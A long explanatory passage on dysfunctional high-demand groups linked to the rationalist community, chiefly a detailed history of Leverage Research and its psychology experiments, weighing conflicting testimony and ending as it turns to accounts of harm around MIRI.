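# High-demand groups in the rationalist community, and what believing the world is at stake does to a group's thinking

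## The rationalist community and the idea of a high-demand group

The rationalist community is a loose network of people who try to reason better, many of whom expect artificial intelligence (AI) to endanger humanity. Its two centres are the web forum LessWrong and the San Francisco Bay Area. Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), an insider's account, describes the community as remarkably functional. By Brennan's count, it has also produced perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, and some of these groups are harmless.

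Four cases have drawn most of the attention. Leverage Research, a Bay Area organisation, tried to build a complete theory of psychology and practised its methods on its own staff. Several people around two Berkeley nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), have described psychological harm, and others dispute what caused it. Former members of Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, report abuse. The Zizians, a splinter group, have links to six violent deaths.

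Many of the people involved held the world-at-stake framing, the belief that humanity's survival was in question and that their own group's actions might decide it. Plenty of people who work on AI risk accept that humanity is in danger without believing that the outcome depends on their own group. But according to Brennan, the Zizians and the researchers at Leverage felt like some of the most important people who had ever lived.

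### The Sequences and the people they drew

Between 2006 and 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, wrote a long series of blog essays on clear thinking, known as the Sequences. According to a history on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the related effective altruism movement, he first wrote for Overcoming Bias, a group blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and in March 2009 he founded LessWrong, using those essays as its initial content. The edited collection, *Rationality*, begins with cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in human judgement, such as looking only for evidence that supports what one already thinks. It compares beliefs to maps that people should keep correcting against the territory, then covers evolution, physics, the mind and ethics. The last part recommends that readers form groups and institutions and develop courses in rationality. In an earlier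 part, Yudkowsky discusses the hazards that affect groups united around exciting ideas.

Readers often took more from the essays than advice about bias. Brennan describes an implicit promise that there is an art of thinking better, and that whoever learns it can solve their own problems, become brilliant and happy, and then join the small elite that shapes humanity's future. Brennan adds that this promise is untrue and appeals most to people with serious problems. Several of Brennan's interviewees thought the Sequences supplied raw material for a cult, but they did not accuse Yudkowsky of running one. Brennan says he keeps his distance from community-building and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him.

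The community's ideas included a belief about the danger of AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer machine, which could do the same again, leaving human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky and others added that such a machine would have no reason to share human values unless somebody had worked out how to give them to it, and that human values are too complicated for this to happen by luck. On this argument, a machine could end humanity without malice, by pursuing goals incompatible with human survival. In the 2000s very few researchers treated this as a real problem, so a reader persuaded by the argument could easily conclude that the experts had missed the most important fact about the century.

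Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran MIRI, has described how quickly this could happen. In *Connecting Your Beliefs* he recalls that one paragraph by Good "ran me over like a train" because it followed from things he already believed. He spent a week looking for counterarguments, concluded that the idea was likely, and spent the next month reading almost everything Yudkowsky had written. He won a visiting fellowship at the Singularity Institute (MIRI's name at the time), quit his job in Los Angeles, moved to Berkeley and got hired. One commenter under the post asked what evidence in a single paragraph could justify devoting a whole life to a possibility. Another replied that the paragraph had supplied no evidence and had only pointed out a conclusion that already followed from Muehlhauser's other beliefs.

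His path runs through most of the community's institutions. MIRI is the oldest; the *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its founding to July 2000. CFAR teaches reasoning techniques in workshops. Benton House, the first rationalist group house, gave readers of the forum somewhere to live together. Alignment Forum's *History of Less Wrong* describes a shift around 2013, when many core members stopped posting, partly because the Bay Area community in the flesh was growing. Yudkowsky turned to AI research and CFAR worked mostly offline. (The EA Forum's version has him turning to fan fiction. Both may be true.)

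Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to do the most good, overlapped with all of this. *Read The Sequences*, a post addressed to newer effective altruists, credits Yudkowsky's essays and his Harry Potter novel with first interesting many people who now do valuable work in the movement. So a newcomer to Berkeley might find a job, a room, a circle of friends and a moral cause among people who had read the same essays. This is convenient, and pleasant when it goes well, but someone who falls out with an employer can lose the rest at the same time.

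### Two virtues

Rationalists praise "taking ideas seriously", which means following a belief to everything it implies and acting on the result. Suppose a woman hears that the friend she had lunch with yesterday has tested positive for Covid. If she takes the idea seriously, she infers that she may be infected too and cancels tomorrow's visit to her grandmother, whereas most people would register the news only as a fact about the friend. Muehlhauser describes beliefs as a web in which a change to one should spread to every belief that depends on it, and he observes that human brains rarely manage this.

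A reader of his post suggested that the failure might be useful, because keeping beliefs in separate compartments protects people from the mistaken ones. A man may be sure that heaven awaits him and still take penicillin when he has pneumonia. If he reasoned consistently from the wrong premise, he might refuse the drug and die.

The other virtue is "agency", or pursuing one's goals even when this goes against custom. For example, a student who wants to work in a laboratory with no advertised openings might write to its head and offer to start by washing glassware, instead of waiting for an advertisement. In *Can You Just Do Things?*, an interview about her book on the subject, Cate Hall defines agency as the capacity to "see and act on all of the degrees of freedom that life offers". Her examples include joining a start-up instead of taking a corporate job.

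Rationalists have themselves criticised the ideal of agency. In *Agency needs nuance*, a LessWrong contributor worried that unqualified praise of agency pushes people to break social norms and use up other people's time and attention. Hall argues that working on AI safety can feel radical inside the Bay Area community even when everybody nearby is doing it, and that people who fear they are morally bad may want somebody to tell them how to be good. Someone in that position has done something bold by ordinary standards but has let the group choose the direction.

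Brennan thinks the two virtues are dangerous together. Countless people have tried the normal courses of action, so the results are known, but a person who breaks with custom because of a theory has no such record and depends entirely on the theory being right. Brennan doesn't want rationalists to give up either virtue, and points out that the same habits led them to sound views on Covid early in the pandemic and to early warnings about AI.

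### What makes a group "high-demand"

The best-known description of such groups comes from the International Cultic Studies Association (ICSA), which studies psychological manipulation and abuse in groups. Michael Langone's *Characteristics Associated with Cultic Groups* (2015) lists fifteen patterns, several of which concern the leader and the doctrine. Members show unquestioning commitment to the leader and treat the leader's beliefs as the truth. The leader answers to no outside authority, and the group discourages or punishes doubt. The group claims a special status, sets itself against the rest of the world, and teaches that its exalted ends justify whatever means it needs.

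The remaining patterns concern life as a member. Leaders control members through shame and guilt and dictate details of their private lives, such as whom to date or when to change jobs. Members give the group excessive amounts of time, live or socialise only with one another, and cut ties with family and old friends. The group suppresses doubt through practices such as long meditation, denunciation sessions or exhausting work. It is preoccupied with recruiting and money. The most loyal members cannot imagine a life outside the group and often fear reprisals if they leave.

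Langone warns that the list is not a "cult scale" and cannot settle whether a given group is a cult. Many respectable institutions would match parts of it. An army, for example, controls its soldiers' dress, housing and hours, although Langone notes that military commanders, unlike cult leaders, answer to somebody.

One of the fifteen patterns, elitism, makes it harder to test whether believing the world is at stake produces high-demand groups. Langone gives a group "on a special mission to save humanity" as an example of elitism. If that counts, any organisation that tries to prevent extinction by AI shows one of the patterns before anyone has looked at how it treats people, and the belief predicts high-demand groups by definition. To keep the belief separate from the demands, this section uses "high-demand group" to mean one that asks for an unusual share of its members' time, loyalty,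 privacy and life decisions, whatever its reasons.

Few scholars of religion defend the word "cult." Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024), in *'Cult' rhetoric in the twenty-first century*, consider it too subjective to be a scholarly category, and more than 2,000 responses to their 2021 survey confirmed that the public hears it as an insult. Yet they have softened their earlier view that scholars should avoid it, because former members sometimes need the word to describe what happened to them. Clinicians have kept it for a similar reason. Langone, writing in 1996 in Psychiatric Times' *Clinical Update Cults*, supposed that therapists are comfortable with "cult" because they see the casualties. He also described a statistical study of 308 former members of 101 groups that produced a scale of psychological abuse with four components: compliance, exploitation, mind control and anxious dependency. Because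 the study sampled only former members, the scale reflects how such groups look to people who left.

ICSA concedes much of the criticism. Langone (2015), in *The Definitional Ambiguity of Cult and ICSA's Mission*, accepts that the term "cult" is fuzzy, compares it with "neurotic" and "right wing", and says that ICSA keeps no list of cults. Thompson and Doherty (2025), scholars of religion and law, went further and told a parliamentary inquiry in the Australian state of Victoria that its language about cults was "empirically invalid". The same parliament also received the sociologist Janja Lalich's version of the checklist, *Characteristics Associated with Cultic Groups*.

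Replacing "cult" with "high-demand group" may not help much. Joseph Laycock (2024), in *A Cult by Any Other Name*, traces "high demand" to a 1972 book by Dean M. Kelley on why conservative churches were growing. Kelley meant it as an ideal type, a simplified model for sorting observations. By 1979 opponents of cults were using the phrase as a more persuasive substitute for "cult", and Laycock argues that it now hides the same prejudice behind an air of expertise. This is a good objection to using the phrase as a verdict, but it has less force when a writer states what a group asked of its members and what resulted, because readers can then judge each demand for themselves.

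People who knew the rationalist groups have also had difficulty deciding what counts as a cult. Brennan uses the word "dysfunctional" to avoid the question. The anonymous 2021 post *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* uses "high-demand group", which it considers more specific because people call all kinds of subcultures cults. It also acknowledges that there are often good reasons to organise a group with some of the features on the checklist.

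### Three versions of the claim

"Believing the world is at stake creates cults" could mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

A high-demand group can form without believing that the world is at stake, as abusive therapy groups and sales organisations do. The belief could still have been necessary for the groups that went wrong inside the rationalist community. Black Lotus is the natural test of this narrower claim, because its members took part of their shared picture of the world from a role-playing game.

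The claim could mean that believing the world is at stake is enough to make any group high-demand sooner or later. One healthy group of sincere believers would refute this. Benton House is the obvious candidate, since its residents thought the future depended on them and seem to have done well there.

Or believing the world is at stake may only make abuse more likely. This is the most plausible version and by far the hardest to check, because it is a claim about rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two out of forty shared houses full of believers become abusive. That would show nothing about the effect of the belief until somebody had counted the abusive houses among similar young people, equally short of money and far from home, who do not think the world is ending. Nobody has a register of such houses, and the known cases came to light because they went wrong, so they cannot be used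 to work out the rate.

### What the evidence is worth

Almost everything on record about these groups comes from people with a stake in the story. Former members are the richest source, but scholars have long argued over how far to trust them. The sociologist Bryan Wilson wrote of "atrocity stories", tales of coercion that former members rehearse and sometimes sell. Thomas and Graham-Hyde find this too cynical, and point out that current members are no more objective, since groups under study tend to introduce visiting researchers to their most enthusiastic people. They advise checking each party's account against the others'. They also cite an estimate that only about 0.23 percent of former members of new religious movements in the United Kingdom criticise their movement in public. Most of the rest may have left quietly with little to tell, so even truthful public testimony can give a poor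 idea of the typical experience.

Anonymous posts are also hard to evaluate. The writer of *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* had befriended a few members between 2016 and 2018, reported no personal harm, and passed on what people in those circles generally knew. Another forum user vouched for the writer's good standing but said this was not an endorsement of the post. Readers still had no way to trace the individual claims. The writer also almost regretted including one item, which was true as far as they knew but was giving readers the wrong overall picture.

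Brennan's interviews have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The interviewees included exes, former clients and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. Brennan is open about these ties and says they brought unusual candour from a community often hostile to outsiders, which is probably right. They may also have made interviewees more tactful, since people who will meet again have reason to go easy on one another and on mutual friends. The ties could not help with the Zizians, who Brennan says have no former members, so any account of life inside the group is speculative.

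Knowledge of the Zizians depends heavily on police and prosecutors, who can compel evidence that interviewers cannot get. But a criminal charge is a claim the prosecution still has to prove. Defence lawyers commonly advise clients to keep quiet before trial, so newspapers may carry only the prosecution's version for a year or more. Even a conviction establishes only that the defendant committed the crime, because juries seldom have to decide whether a theory the defendant read on a blog influenced it.

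## Leverage Research: a psychology project that experimented on its own staff

Leverage Research began in 2011 as a handful of young people who wanted to improve the world and thought they would have to understand the human mind first. For eight and a half years, mostly in Oakland, California, its members tested the psychological techniques they were inventing on themselves and one another. Many of them also shared a building. The founder, Geoff Anders, dissolved the project in June 2019, after some researchers had come to fear that colleagues were infecting them with what they called demons. A much smaller organisation kept the name and turned to the history of science.

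The fullest history is *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* by the writer Lydia Laurenson, which professional fact-checkers reviewed before she published it in 2026. She is open about not being neutral. One of her main sources is a close friend who married another main source, and she gave a toast at their wedding. In late 2020 she also began to sense something "demonic" herself around some former members. She is therefore a good guide to what members believe happened, but a weaker one to whether the strange effects they report were real. Leverage Research published its own history, with questions and answers, in 2023, in which it admits a number of mistakes but still rates the early work highly.

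### From a Brooklyn house to an Oakland apartment block

Anders told Laurenson that as a teenager he mapped out his life. He planned to work out philosophy, then psychology, use both to understand groups and whole societies, and then intervene. His diagram of the plan begins with a box labeled "Answer all philosophical questions" and ends, about ten boxes later, with improving the world as much as possible. He admired Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*, in which a mathematician foresees the fall of a galactic empire and sets up a secret society of scientists to shorten the dark age that will follow.

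Anders wrote a theory of psychology while studying for a doctorate in philosophy at Rutgers University, then sought funding from donors. He argued that the world's worst problems persist because people understand human behaviour so badly, and that more money or technology won't fix that. Jaan Tallinn, a software billionaire and early funder of effective altruism, heard the pitch in a New York hotel room, where Anders also showed him a spreadsheet logging more than a hundred hours of work a week. Tallinn gave $100,000. Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder, then gave several hundred thousand more.

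The group started in a house in Brooklyn and moved to a large one in Oakland. By 2014 it had taken over a four-storey apartment building on Lake Merritt known as 454, after its street number. Many of its recruits came from the rationalist and effective altruist network. Nevin Freeman, the fifth employee, had found LessWrong through an article on an environmental website and held a visiting fellowship at MIRI. He had given half his salary to people working on AI, then redirected the money to Anders before joining him. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, who became the organisation's spokesperson after the break-up, points out in *Updates from Leverage Research* (2021) that Leverage ran the first two effective altruism summits, in 2013 and 2014, and lent volunteer instructors to CFAR's workshops for more than a year.

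By its own estimate Leverage had 45 people at its peak and used up 140 person-years of work. The nonprofit side cost $3.8 million.

Although many members came from circles that worried about AI, they did not work on it for long. By mid-2014 the group had ruled out research on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do whatever a human mind can, because it judged the work too risky. It relied instead on what Leverage Research calls the human self-improvement cycle, in which researchers who understood people well enough to improve themselves would then understand people better still, and so on. This is I. J. Good's argument about self-improving machines, applied to people. Members also tried to practise "heroic responsibility", taking on as much as they could of everything wrong with the world. So Leverage's belief that the world was at stake came mainly from thinking that civilisation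 was failing and that a small group with better tools could fix it, and owed little to any particular forecast of extinction.

In 2015 the group began to concentrate on psychological training and set up Paradigm Academy, a for-profit sister company that planned to fund itself with a share of its trainees' future earnings. Members wanted to know why a few people, especially Elon Musk, can run several difficult companies at once while most founders struggle with one. Freeman recalls that they decided the answer was personality. In 2017, at a fundraising meeting for Paradigm, Anders promised Thiel that within three years he would find or create ten "masters", people who excelled at some discipline.

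### Connection Theory and its tools

Anders's Connection Theory starts from the claim that people have certain basic goals and that their beliefs and actions serve those goals. In this theory, even a habit that looks irrational has a logic, because some belief links it to something the person wants. Finding and changing that belief should therefore change the habit.

Charting was the technique for finding it. A person described a feeling or habit, then worked with a partner to write each belief or goal behind it in a box and draw arrows showing which led to which. Freeman, for example, felt very uncomfortable walking past strangers on the pavement. He and a colleague traced the discomfort to beliefs about how society marks some people as creepy, decided these beliefs were irrational, and talked them over until he felt them shift. He remembers waves of tingling and relaxation, and says he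 was notably less anxious in public afterwards.

A second tool, belief reporting, dates from 2014 and lets a person test whether she believes a statement or its opposite. She takes a sentence such as "I love my partner", firmly intends to tell the truth, and reports what she finds she "really" believes. Researchers often used this to fill in the boxes of a chart. Brennan warns that someone who is annoyed with her partner one evening may find that she cannot sincerely report loving him, take the result for a deep fact about herself, and end the relationship. People were trying to live by a model of the mind much simpler than their actual minds, and Brennan thinks this alone could damage their mental health.

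The case for these tools rested on stories like Freeman's. One researcher had suffered incapacitating headaches since she was seven. In 2016 she charted her beliefs about a nerve that a doctor had linked to the headaches, and eight years later she told Laurenson that she no longer lost days to the pain. Other members used charting to raise their scores in Super Hexagon, a computer game that depends on fast reflexes.

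Anders argued that results like these could be trusted without controlled trials. If you took a pill and floated off the ground for five minutes, and a second pill from the same jar had the same effect, you would hardly need a randomised experiment to believe in the pills. Tyler Alterman, who had worked in psychology laboratories before he joined, says that he and others concluded that people looking for very large effects could find things ordinary scientists overlooked.

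The argument works for levitation because people never levitate spontaneously, but headaches and anxiety come and go without treatment, and they respond to hope and attention. With dozens of people trying one technique after another for years, a few would have had dramatic recoveries even if every technique had been useless. Charting may well have helped some people, since it let them talk through an irrational fear with a patient colleague, but the group could not tell from the successes whether Connection Theory was true. Some people also shook for hours during sessions, or screamed and cried for no identifiable reason. Most members treated this as irrelevant.

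Outsiders had raised a related objection almost at the start. A reader recounts the exchange in the LessWrong discussion of *In Defense of Attempting Hard Things*, a December 2021 essay by Cathleen, Leverage's former head of operations. When Anders presented the theory on the forum in 2012, Yudkowsky asked what it predicted that mainstream cognitive science did not. Anders replied, roughly, that it made no general predictions, but that a detailed map of one person's beliefs allowed good predictions about that person. Another member, PJ Eby, answered that any such map would do that, whatever theory the mapmaker held. By this reader's account, Leverage then stopped trying to persuade the forum.

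Inside the building, people kept using the tools on one another in the long guided conversations that rationalists call debugging. According to *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, Leverage expected every employee to have sessions with a "trainer" and to train others, and trainers both judged employees' work and acted as their therapists. A former employee, also anonymous, replied under the post that this was wrong. This person, who had spent several years there, said that training was optional, that people could choose or refuse a particular trainer, and that trainers had no say over performance or pay, but that members of two smaller groups did normally train each other.

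Both descriptions could be accurate, for different teams. But the two roles were hard to separate even where no formal rule joined them, because trainers were colleagues and often neighbours, and they remembered what they had learned. Cathleen writes that her trainers had come to hold negative views about her mind. Colleagues sometimes hinted at these views, but nobody told her what they were, so she could not answer them. The work was also hard on the trainers. In some groups, Brennan's interviewees say, a trainer might break someone down in a six-hour session and then lie awake with panic attacks caused by her own sessions.

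By 2016 Leverage's recruiters were reading candidates a warning from the staff handbook, which listed severe depression and paranoia among the apparent side effects of the techniques. But not everyone was warned. Leverage also helped run the Pareto Fellowship, a summer programme of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and hired four of its eighteen fellows. Leverage says that participants reported very positive experiences. One fellow wrote under the *Common knowledge* post that the programme had involved the same kind of psychological experimentation, that nobody had told the fellows in advance, and that some of them had no idea Leverage was involved.

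### Bodywork, and how "demons" stopped being a metaphor

In 2015 a funder interested in energy healing introduced several members to a healer. Alterman expected nonsense. The next day he found himself shaking and then lying on the floor in a trance. When he came out of it, colleagues he considered emotionally inexpressive nerds were weeping. Several of them signed up for the healer's two-year course, which cost about $10,000 each. Another practitioner, whom Laurenson calls David, became a visiting lecturer in 2017.

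At Leverage, "bodywork" usually meant that one person laid a hand lightly on another, or held it nearby, and paid close attention to what both of them felt. James Dama, a physicist Leverage was recruiting, says he felt as if he had slept for a month after a demonstration, and that his tolerance for caffeine had vanished. He says the experience helped persuade him to move to California. Researchers soon combined bodywork with charting. One of them drew the chart while another touched the subject and tried to "read" the body. They hoped to get past what they called the partition, a boundary in the mind that seemed to close off areas people found strangely hard to focus on.

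Leverage's researchers drifted into talking about demons by small steps, starting from the sensible observation that people pick up moods and expectations from one another without speaking. They reasoned that mental processes could therefore pass between people through fleeting facial expressions and other cues that nobody consciously notices. They began to call such processes "demons", as a figure of speech. Most people have experienced a mild version, when they keep hearing someone else's voice arguing in their head after a heated discussion.

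Members then began to describe mental images that more than one person seemed to share. During a bodywork session, Anders vividly pictured a warehouse with packages moving along conveyor belts. When he described it, two colleagues exclaimed that they had found the warehouse too. To judge this coincidence, one would need to know how many images the group had described by then and how many had matched nothing. Members called such images "intention objects", and some felt that the objects had a will of their own. To a number of researchers, the word "demon" now seemed a plain description. In November 2018, Anders gave an internal talk about where the research was running into "magic".

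Then some members decided that the objects were contagious. Dama, who had modelled diseases, developed a model in which an object copies itself inside its host like a virus, and he held meetings where representatives of the main subgroups shared information about cases. Colleagues told Tee Barnett, who had joined in 2018, that he was passing objects to them without meaning to, "sort of like a germ". His subgroup cleansed itself with group meditations of ten to fifteen minutes, which he found surprisingly helpful. But when its members asked him to stop seeing a good friend, he refused and left the subgroup.

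Barnett's colleagues believed they could detect an object in him even if he couldn't sense it himself. Nothing he reported about his own mind could count against them, because they would expect an unknowing carrier to sincerely deny having one. Three women also told Emily Crotteau, one of the leading bodywork practitioners, that they'd had nightmares about a figure resembling Barnett. She and others went to talk to him because he might be causing the dreams unconsciously, which he could hardly disprove.

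Freeman tried to introduce evidence that could count for or against his colleagues' claims. Some of them believed they could read information from a person several feet away, so he suggested putting the person behind a wall and asking them only whether anyone was there. They brought him other examples, and each time he could see an ordinary way they might have got the information. He still thinks they were onto something real.

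Members call the last months of 2018 the Intention War. Groups that had already competed for status, money and romantic partners now had reason to think that rivals might be attacking or infecting them. Brennan reports that even deciding whose turn it was to get the groceries meant working around somebody's beliefs about demons.

### Housing, secrecy and the warnings that failed

On 4 July 2018 Crotteau called a meeting on the safety of bodywork and recommended slowing the research. She brought a list of the ill effects she had seen, including severe headaches, fever, nausea and an inability to be around people. Colleagues added panic attacks, paralysis and rashes. By her account, Anders rebuked her soon afterwards for making others less willing to experiment. Anders says he believed that she and her friends were trying to monopolise bodywork. Laurenson says that the technique quickly impressed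 funders and that the promise of ten masters still stood. Crotteau considered leaving, but stayed because she expected things to get much worse and did not want to abandon the others.

One of the people who knew most about the technique gave the warning early, but it had very little effect. Leverage had also weakened most of the outside checks that a typical workplace has, where a worried employee would have talked to friends elsewhere, or a client or reviewer would have asked awkward questions.

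Housing was one of them. The *Common knowledge* post estimates that perhaps half the members lived at 454, and says the group particularly encouraged new members to live there. Residents could run into a colleague they had fallen out with that same evening, and might have to find a new home if they resigned. Laurenson adds that foreign staff depended on their jobs for their visas. A former employee who replied to the post felt none of this pressure. This person had moved in for convenience after relocating from the East Coast, moved out shortly afterwards, and noticed nobody minding. The difference may lie mainly in what people had to fall back on. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of dysfunctional groups, told Brennan that people have very different experiences of the same group, largely depending on whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave.

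Leverage also had "information management" rules from April 2012 until the end. Leverage Research explains that it feared misuse of its discoveries and could not tell how powerful a cycle of human self-improvement might become. Accounts differ on how strict the rules were. *Common knowledge* says that members signed an agreement to publish almost nothing, and that one was sternly reprimanded for starting a personal blog on unrelated topics. The former employee remembers a policy milder than those of some ordinary companies, which allowed personal blogs and required permission only for publishing research online or taking on long-term clients. Even the milder version kept the research away from critics, so nobody outside could tell the group whether its results were as powerful as it feared.

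Secrecy also spread within the group. When a new class of trainees arrived in 2015, Anders told the older members to keep certain secrets from them and told the trainees to find the secrets out. The older members won, although they all lived in the same building. In late 2017 a researcher set off an alarm by using an automatic tool to copy files from a server for her work, and it looked as if she was hacking her employer. By early 2019 several researchers had stopped telling Anders and the other teams about some of their findings.

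The most careful argument about what this did to the research came later, from an outsider who had known some of the founders through meetups in Boston. He suggests that after Connection Theory got a cool reception, the group stopped looking to publication for feedback. Its members were together nearly all the time, and their shared ideas drifted so far from other people's that they came to feel outsiders lacked the background to judge them. As a result, he argues, they could not tell whether a discovery was new or worth having. He had read the reports that Anders eventually released and saw no breakthrough in them. Anders disagreed, and they made a bet. If a paper drawing mainly on the pre-2019 research gathers 100 citations from people who never worked for Leverage by October 2032, the outsider will give $100 to a charity of Anders's choice. Otherwise, Anders will give $100 to a charity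 of the outsider's choice.

Publishing its claims would have let outsiders test them, though it would not have been enough to make them reliable. Academic psychologists had published many findings that nobody could later reproduce, and this replication crisis was part of the reason Leverage's members distrusted universities.

Leverage's funders reassured several members. Dama met one at a workshop and concluded that Leverage had serious connections. Alterman, who had wondered whether everyone was acting out a grandiose dream, had fewer doubts after he found a wealthy technology founder drinking milk from the carton in the kitchen at night. Cathleen asks critics why so many clever people would have put money and effort into the project if it had nothing to show. One reader replied that donors of this kind back a hundred long shots in the hope that one will succeed, so their support is weak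 evidence that any particular one is working.

According to the *Common knowledge* post, the story within the group was that Leverage had the only plan that could possibly work, and that nobody outside it could save the world. The writer worried that people who think theirs is one of the few projects that matter, and that existing institutions can't help with it, will put up with arrangements they would find alarming anywhere else. The former employee never believed the story or felt pressure to, and kept admiring MIRI and donating to other causes while working there.

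Leverage's official history doesn't make clear how many people believed it. According to that history, the hiring policy was to look for people who would persist despite opposition, could cope with large changes in their view of the world, and enjoyed intellectual disagreement. A pioneering laboratory might choose its staff the same way, but the policy would also have screened out many of the people whom an outsider's objection could have persuaded.

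Members had thought about the risk of becoming a cult. Crotteau recalls that they watched and rewatched a video called "How to Start a Cult" and a documentary about a film-maker who poses as a guru and acquires sincere followers. Both are about leaders, but Brennan's interviewees insist that Leverage had no single wrongdoer and that the worst behaviour came from below, in research groups where everyone was both victim and perpetrator. Even so, Anders had the authority to slow bodywork down in July 2018 and didn't use it. He has since said that his own reasoning "did not work nearly as well" in that period, perhaps as a result of the psychological experiments.

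### The break-up

In mid-2019 Anders spoke with one of the leaders of the psychology work, who seemed to him worn down and miserable. On 30 June he called everyone into the room at 454 where a wall of staff photographs showed who was working with whom. He told them that the organisation no longer served its purpose and began to take the photographs down, crying. Many did not fully grasp what had happened until they had to hand back their keys. Most people got one month's notice, and some also got a little money to help them through the transition.

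Leverage Research gives three causes for the project's end. Its leaders, including Anders, had little management skill or experience. The teams had grown apart. "Intention research", its name for the work that grew out of bodywork, had set people against one another, and some researchers seemed to be suffering ill effects from it. The organisation thinks the project might have survived if any one of the three had gone differently.

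The successor, often called Leverage 2.0, had four remote staff in 2021. It writes and publishes case studies on the early history of electricity. It has capped most donations at $10,000 a year from an individual and $50,000 from an organisation, so that its size keeps pace with public understanding of its work. The Thiel Foundation, which was giving $135,000 a year, is exempt.

### The accounts of 2021

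For two years hardly anyone outside heard what had happened. In September 2021 an anonymous writer noticed that Anders had won a small grant and was seeking money from people who knew nothing of the project's past, and decided to describe that past in the *Common knowledge* post. Hesketh-Rowe replied on Leverage's behalf within days. In a comment under the post, she addressed specific points, such as the organisation's policies on dating among staff. In a post of her own, she said she had not been there in the early years and described a brave and friendly intellectual community with plenty of "interpersonal drama", which had since had to grow up. She also announced that Leverage would release charting and belief reporting to the public, with warnings. She wrote that the dangers of psychological experiments are often underappreciated, and asked anyone harmed by such techniques to get in touch.

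The following month Zoe Curzi, a researcher at Leverage from 2017 to 2019, published an essay of more than 8,000 words. Laurenson quotes her as describing "many months of near constant terror at being mentally invaded". On most nights for months, Curzi prayed for hours to be rid of demons she felt she had caught from colleagues. She called this insane but said its effects on her had been real. She also reported symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder and many symptoms from a list of the after-effects of leaving cults.

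Former colleagues told Laurenson that they supported Curzi, and some were grateful to her for speaking out, but many thought she had described other people inaccurately. Several objected to her account of "séances", saying they had used the word for something different from what she implied. One member of Curzi's own working group said that many of her details were the opposite of what had happened. Curzi had also written that she believed at least one person had suffered a breakdown because of the work. The person she most likely meant and that person's manager both deny it, and Laurenson found little evidence that it occurred. Curzi declined to comment.

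The central claim, that people lived in fear of mental contagion, has better support. Barnett spent time in the same working group, and his account of the cleansing meditations and invisible germs closely matches Curzi's. In the LessWrong discussion *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, someone who had stayed with the group for a couple of months in 2014 confirmed parts of the background, but had left long before any talk of demons and could not vouch for that part. This visitor remembered people who thought human nature almost endlessly changeable, worked about eighty hours a week and planned to turn themselves into figures like Musk to take over the world. The former employee flatly denied that taking over the world was the stated purpose, but joined later, so the two may be describing different years.

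Cathleen's essay followed in December. She had run the project's operations for years, and she argued that its members had made important discoveries about how minds work and that outsiders had dismissed these without curiosity. She also thought it odd to suppose that the leaders had spent six years trying to brainwash people and then closed the project in the seventh, once they had succeeded. This is a fair argument against a deliberate plot, but most of the harm that former members describe could have come from people who sincerely believed in the techniques and had nobody to tell them to stop.

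Most of her readers sympathized with what she had been through but were unconvinced by the discoveries. One said the essay had given them more empathy for the people involved, but that evidence of valuable results was still missing. Another wished there were more groups like Leverage, provided they dropped the leader worship and secrecy and spent most of their time making things that other people could judge.

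### Who came to harm

Leverage conducted its own inquiry into members' experiences and published the report in April 2022. It found that most of the roughly forty-five members had positive experiences and that three to five had very negative ones. It also listed mistakes, including disdain for conventional wisdom, too much tolerance of conflict, and too much reliance on psychological solutions. The organisation has since called the early project "certainly hubristic, in a sense".

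Crotteau and Dama took part in the inquiry hoping it would hold people to account, and now feel that it whitewashed what happened. Their suspicion is understandable, because Leverage was investigating itself. The inquiry's figures are troubling even at face value, since three to five people out of forty-five is between 7 and 11 per cent. Most of the trouble occurred in the psychology teams during about the last eighteen months, so the risk was presumably a good deal higher for somebody who joined one of those teams in 2018.

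Leverage counts Cathleen, the project's best-known defender, among the three to five people it hurt most. She writes that close collaborators turned against her for reasons she never learned, and that only one person from the project had since asked how she was. Leverage calls her account of the project the most accurate yet published. So the testimony can't be sorted into unharmed loyalists and harmed critics.

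The positive reports are numerous and specific. The former employee who replied to the *Common knowledge* post called Leverage the best intellectual environment of their life and said the training had lastingly reduced their social anxiety. They said the worst part was hostility from other rationalists and effective altruists, including hate mail. Crotteau remembers the early years as idyllic, but neither she nor Dama, whom she later married, feels fully recovered. Dama told Laurenson that he still has panic attacks so severe that he cannot drive.

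How well things went seems to have depended largely on the team. Brennan's interviewees say that teams with outside goals, such as Reserve, worked better than those that spent ten hours at a time debugging one another, and that people inside Leverage already regarded the debugging teams as "cultier". Freeman, Alterman and others founded Reserve in 2018 as a company working on stablecoins, digital currencies designed to keep a steady value. According to the *Common knowledge* post, its purpose was to raise money for Leverage and Paradigm. The money came too late to help them, but Freeman still runs the company, and its token had a total value of more than $60 million in June 2026.

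Brennan concludes that an outside goal keeps a group sane. Whether a currency holds its price doesn't depend on what its makers believe about one another's minds. But steadier people may also have chosen the practical work, and nobody assigned members to teams at random, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. Freeman's case gives some support to Brennan's explanation. He practised and valued charting and helped with the psychology research on and off, but he also asked for the test with the wall.

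Curzi's essay also set off arguments about other organisations. The visitor from 2014 rated Leverage about nine out of ten for distorting its members' sense of reality, and rated MIRI, CFAR and every other group they knew seven or below. Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, was less sure the gap was so wide, and that October she compared her own experience there with Curzi's at Leverage.

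## The circle around MIRI and CFAR: accounts of psychological harm and the dispute over their cause

Taylor had joined MIRI in 2015, after a master's degree at Stanford. She had turned down a better-paid job at Google because she thought AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people actually want, mattered more. She also liked her new colleagues, who arranged their lives around ideas from the Sequences, several of which she had reached on her own. Some people already worried that MIRI was a cult. This didn't trouble her much, because she thought an unusual belief could be true and small groups had sometimes mattered a great deal in history.

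She did some of her best research at MIRI and left in June 2017. That October she had a psychotic break. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and another two in a halfway house.

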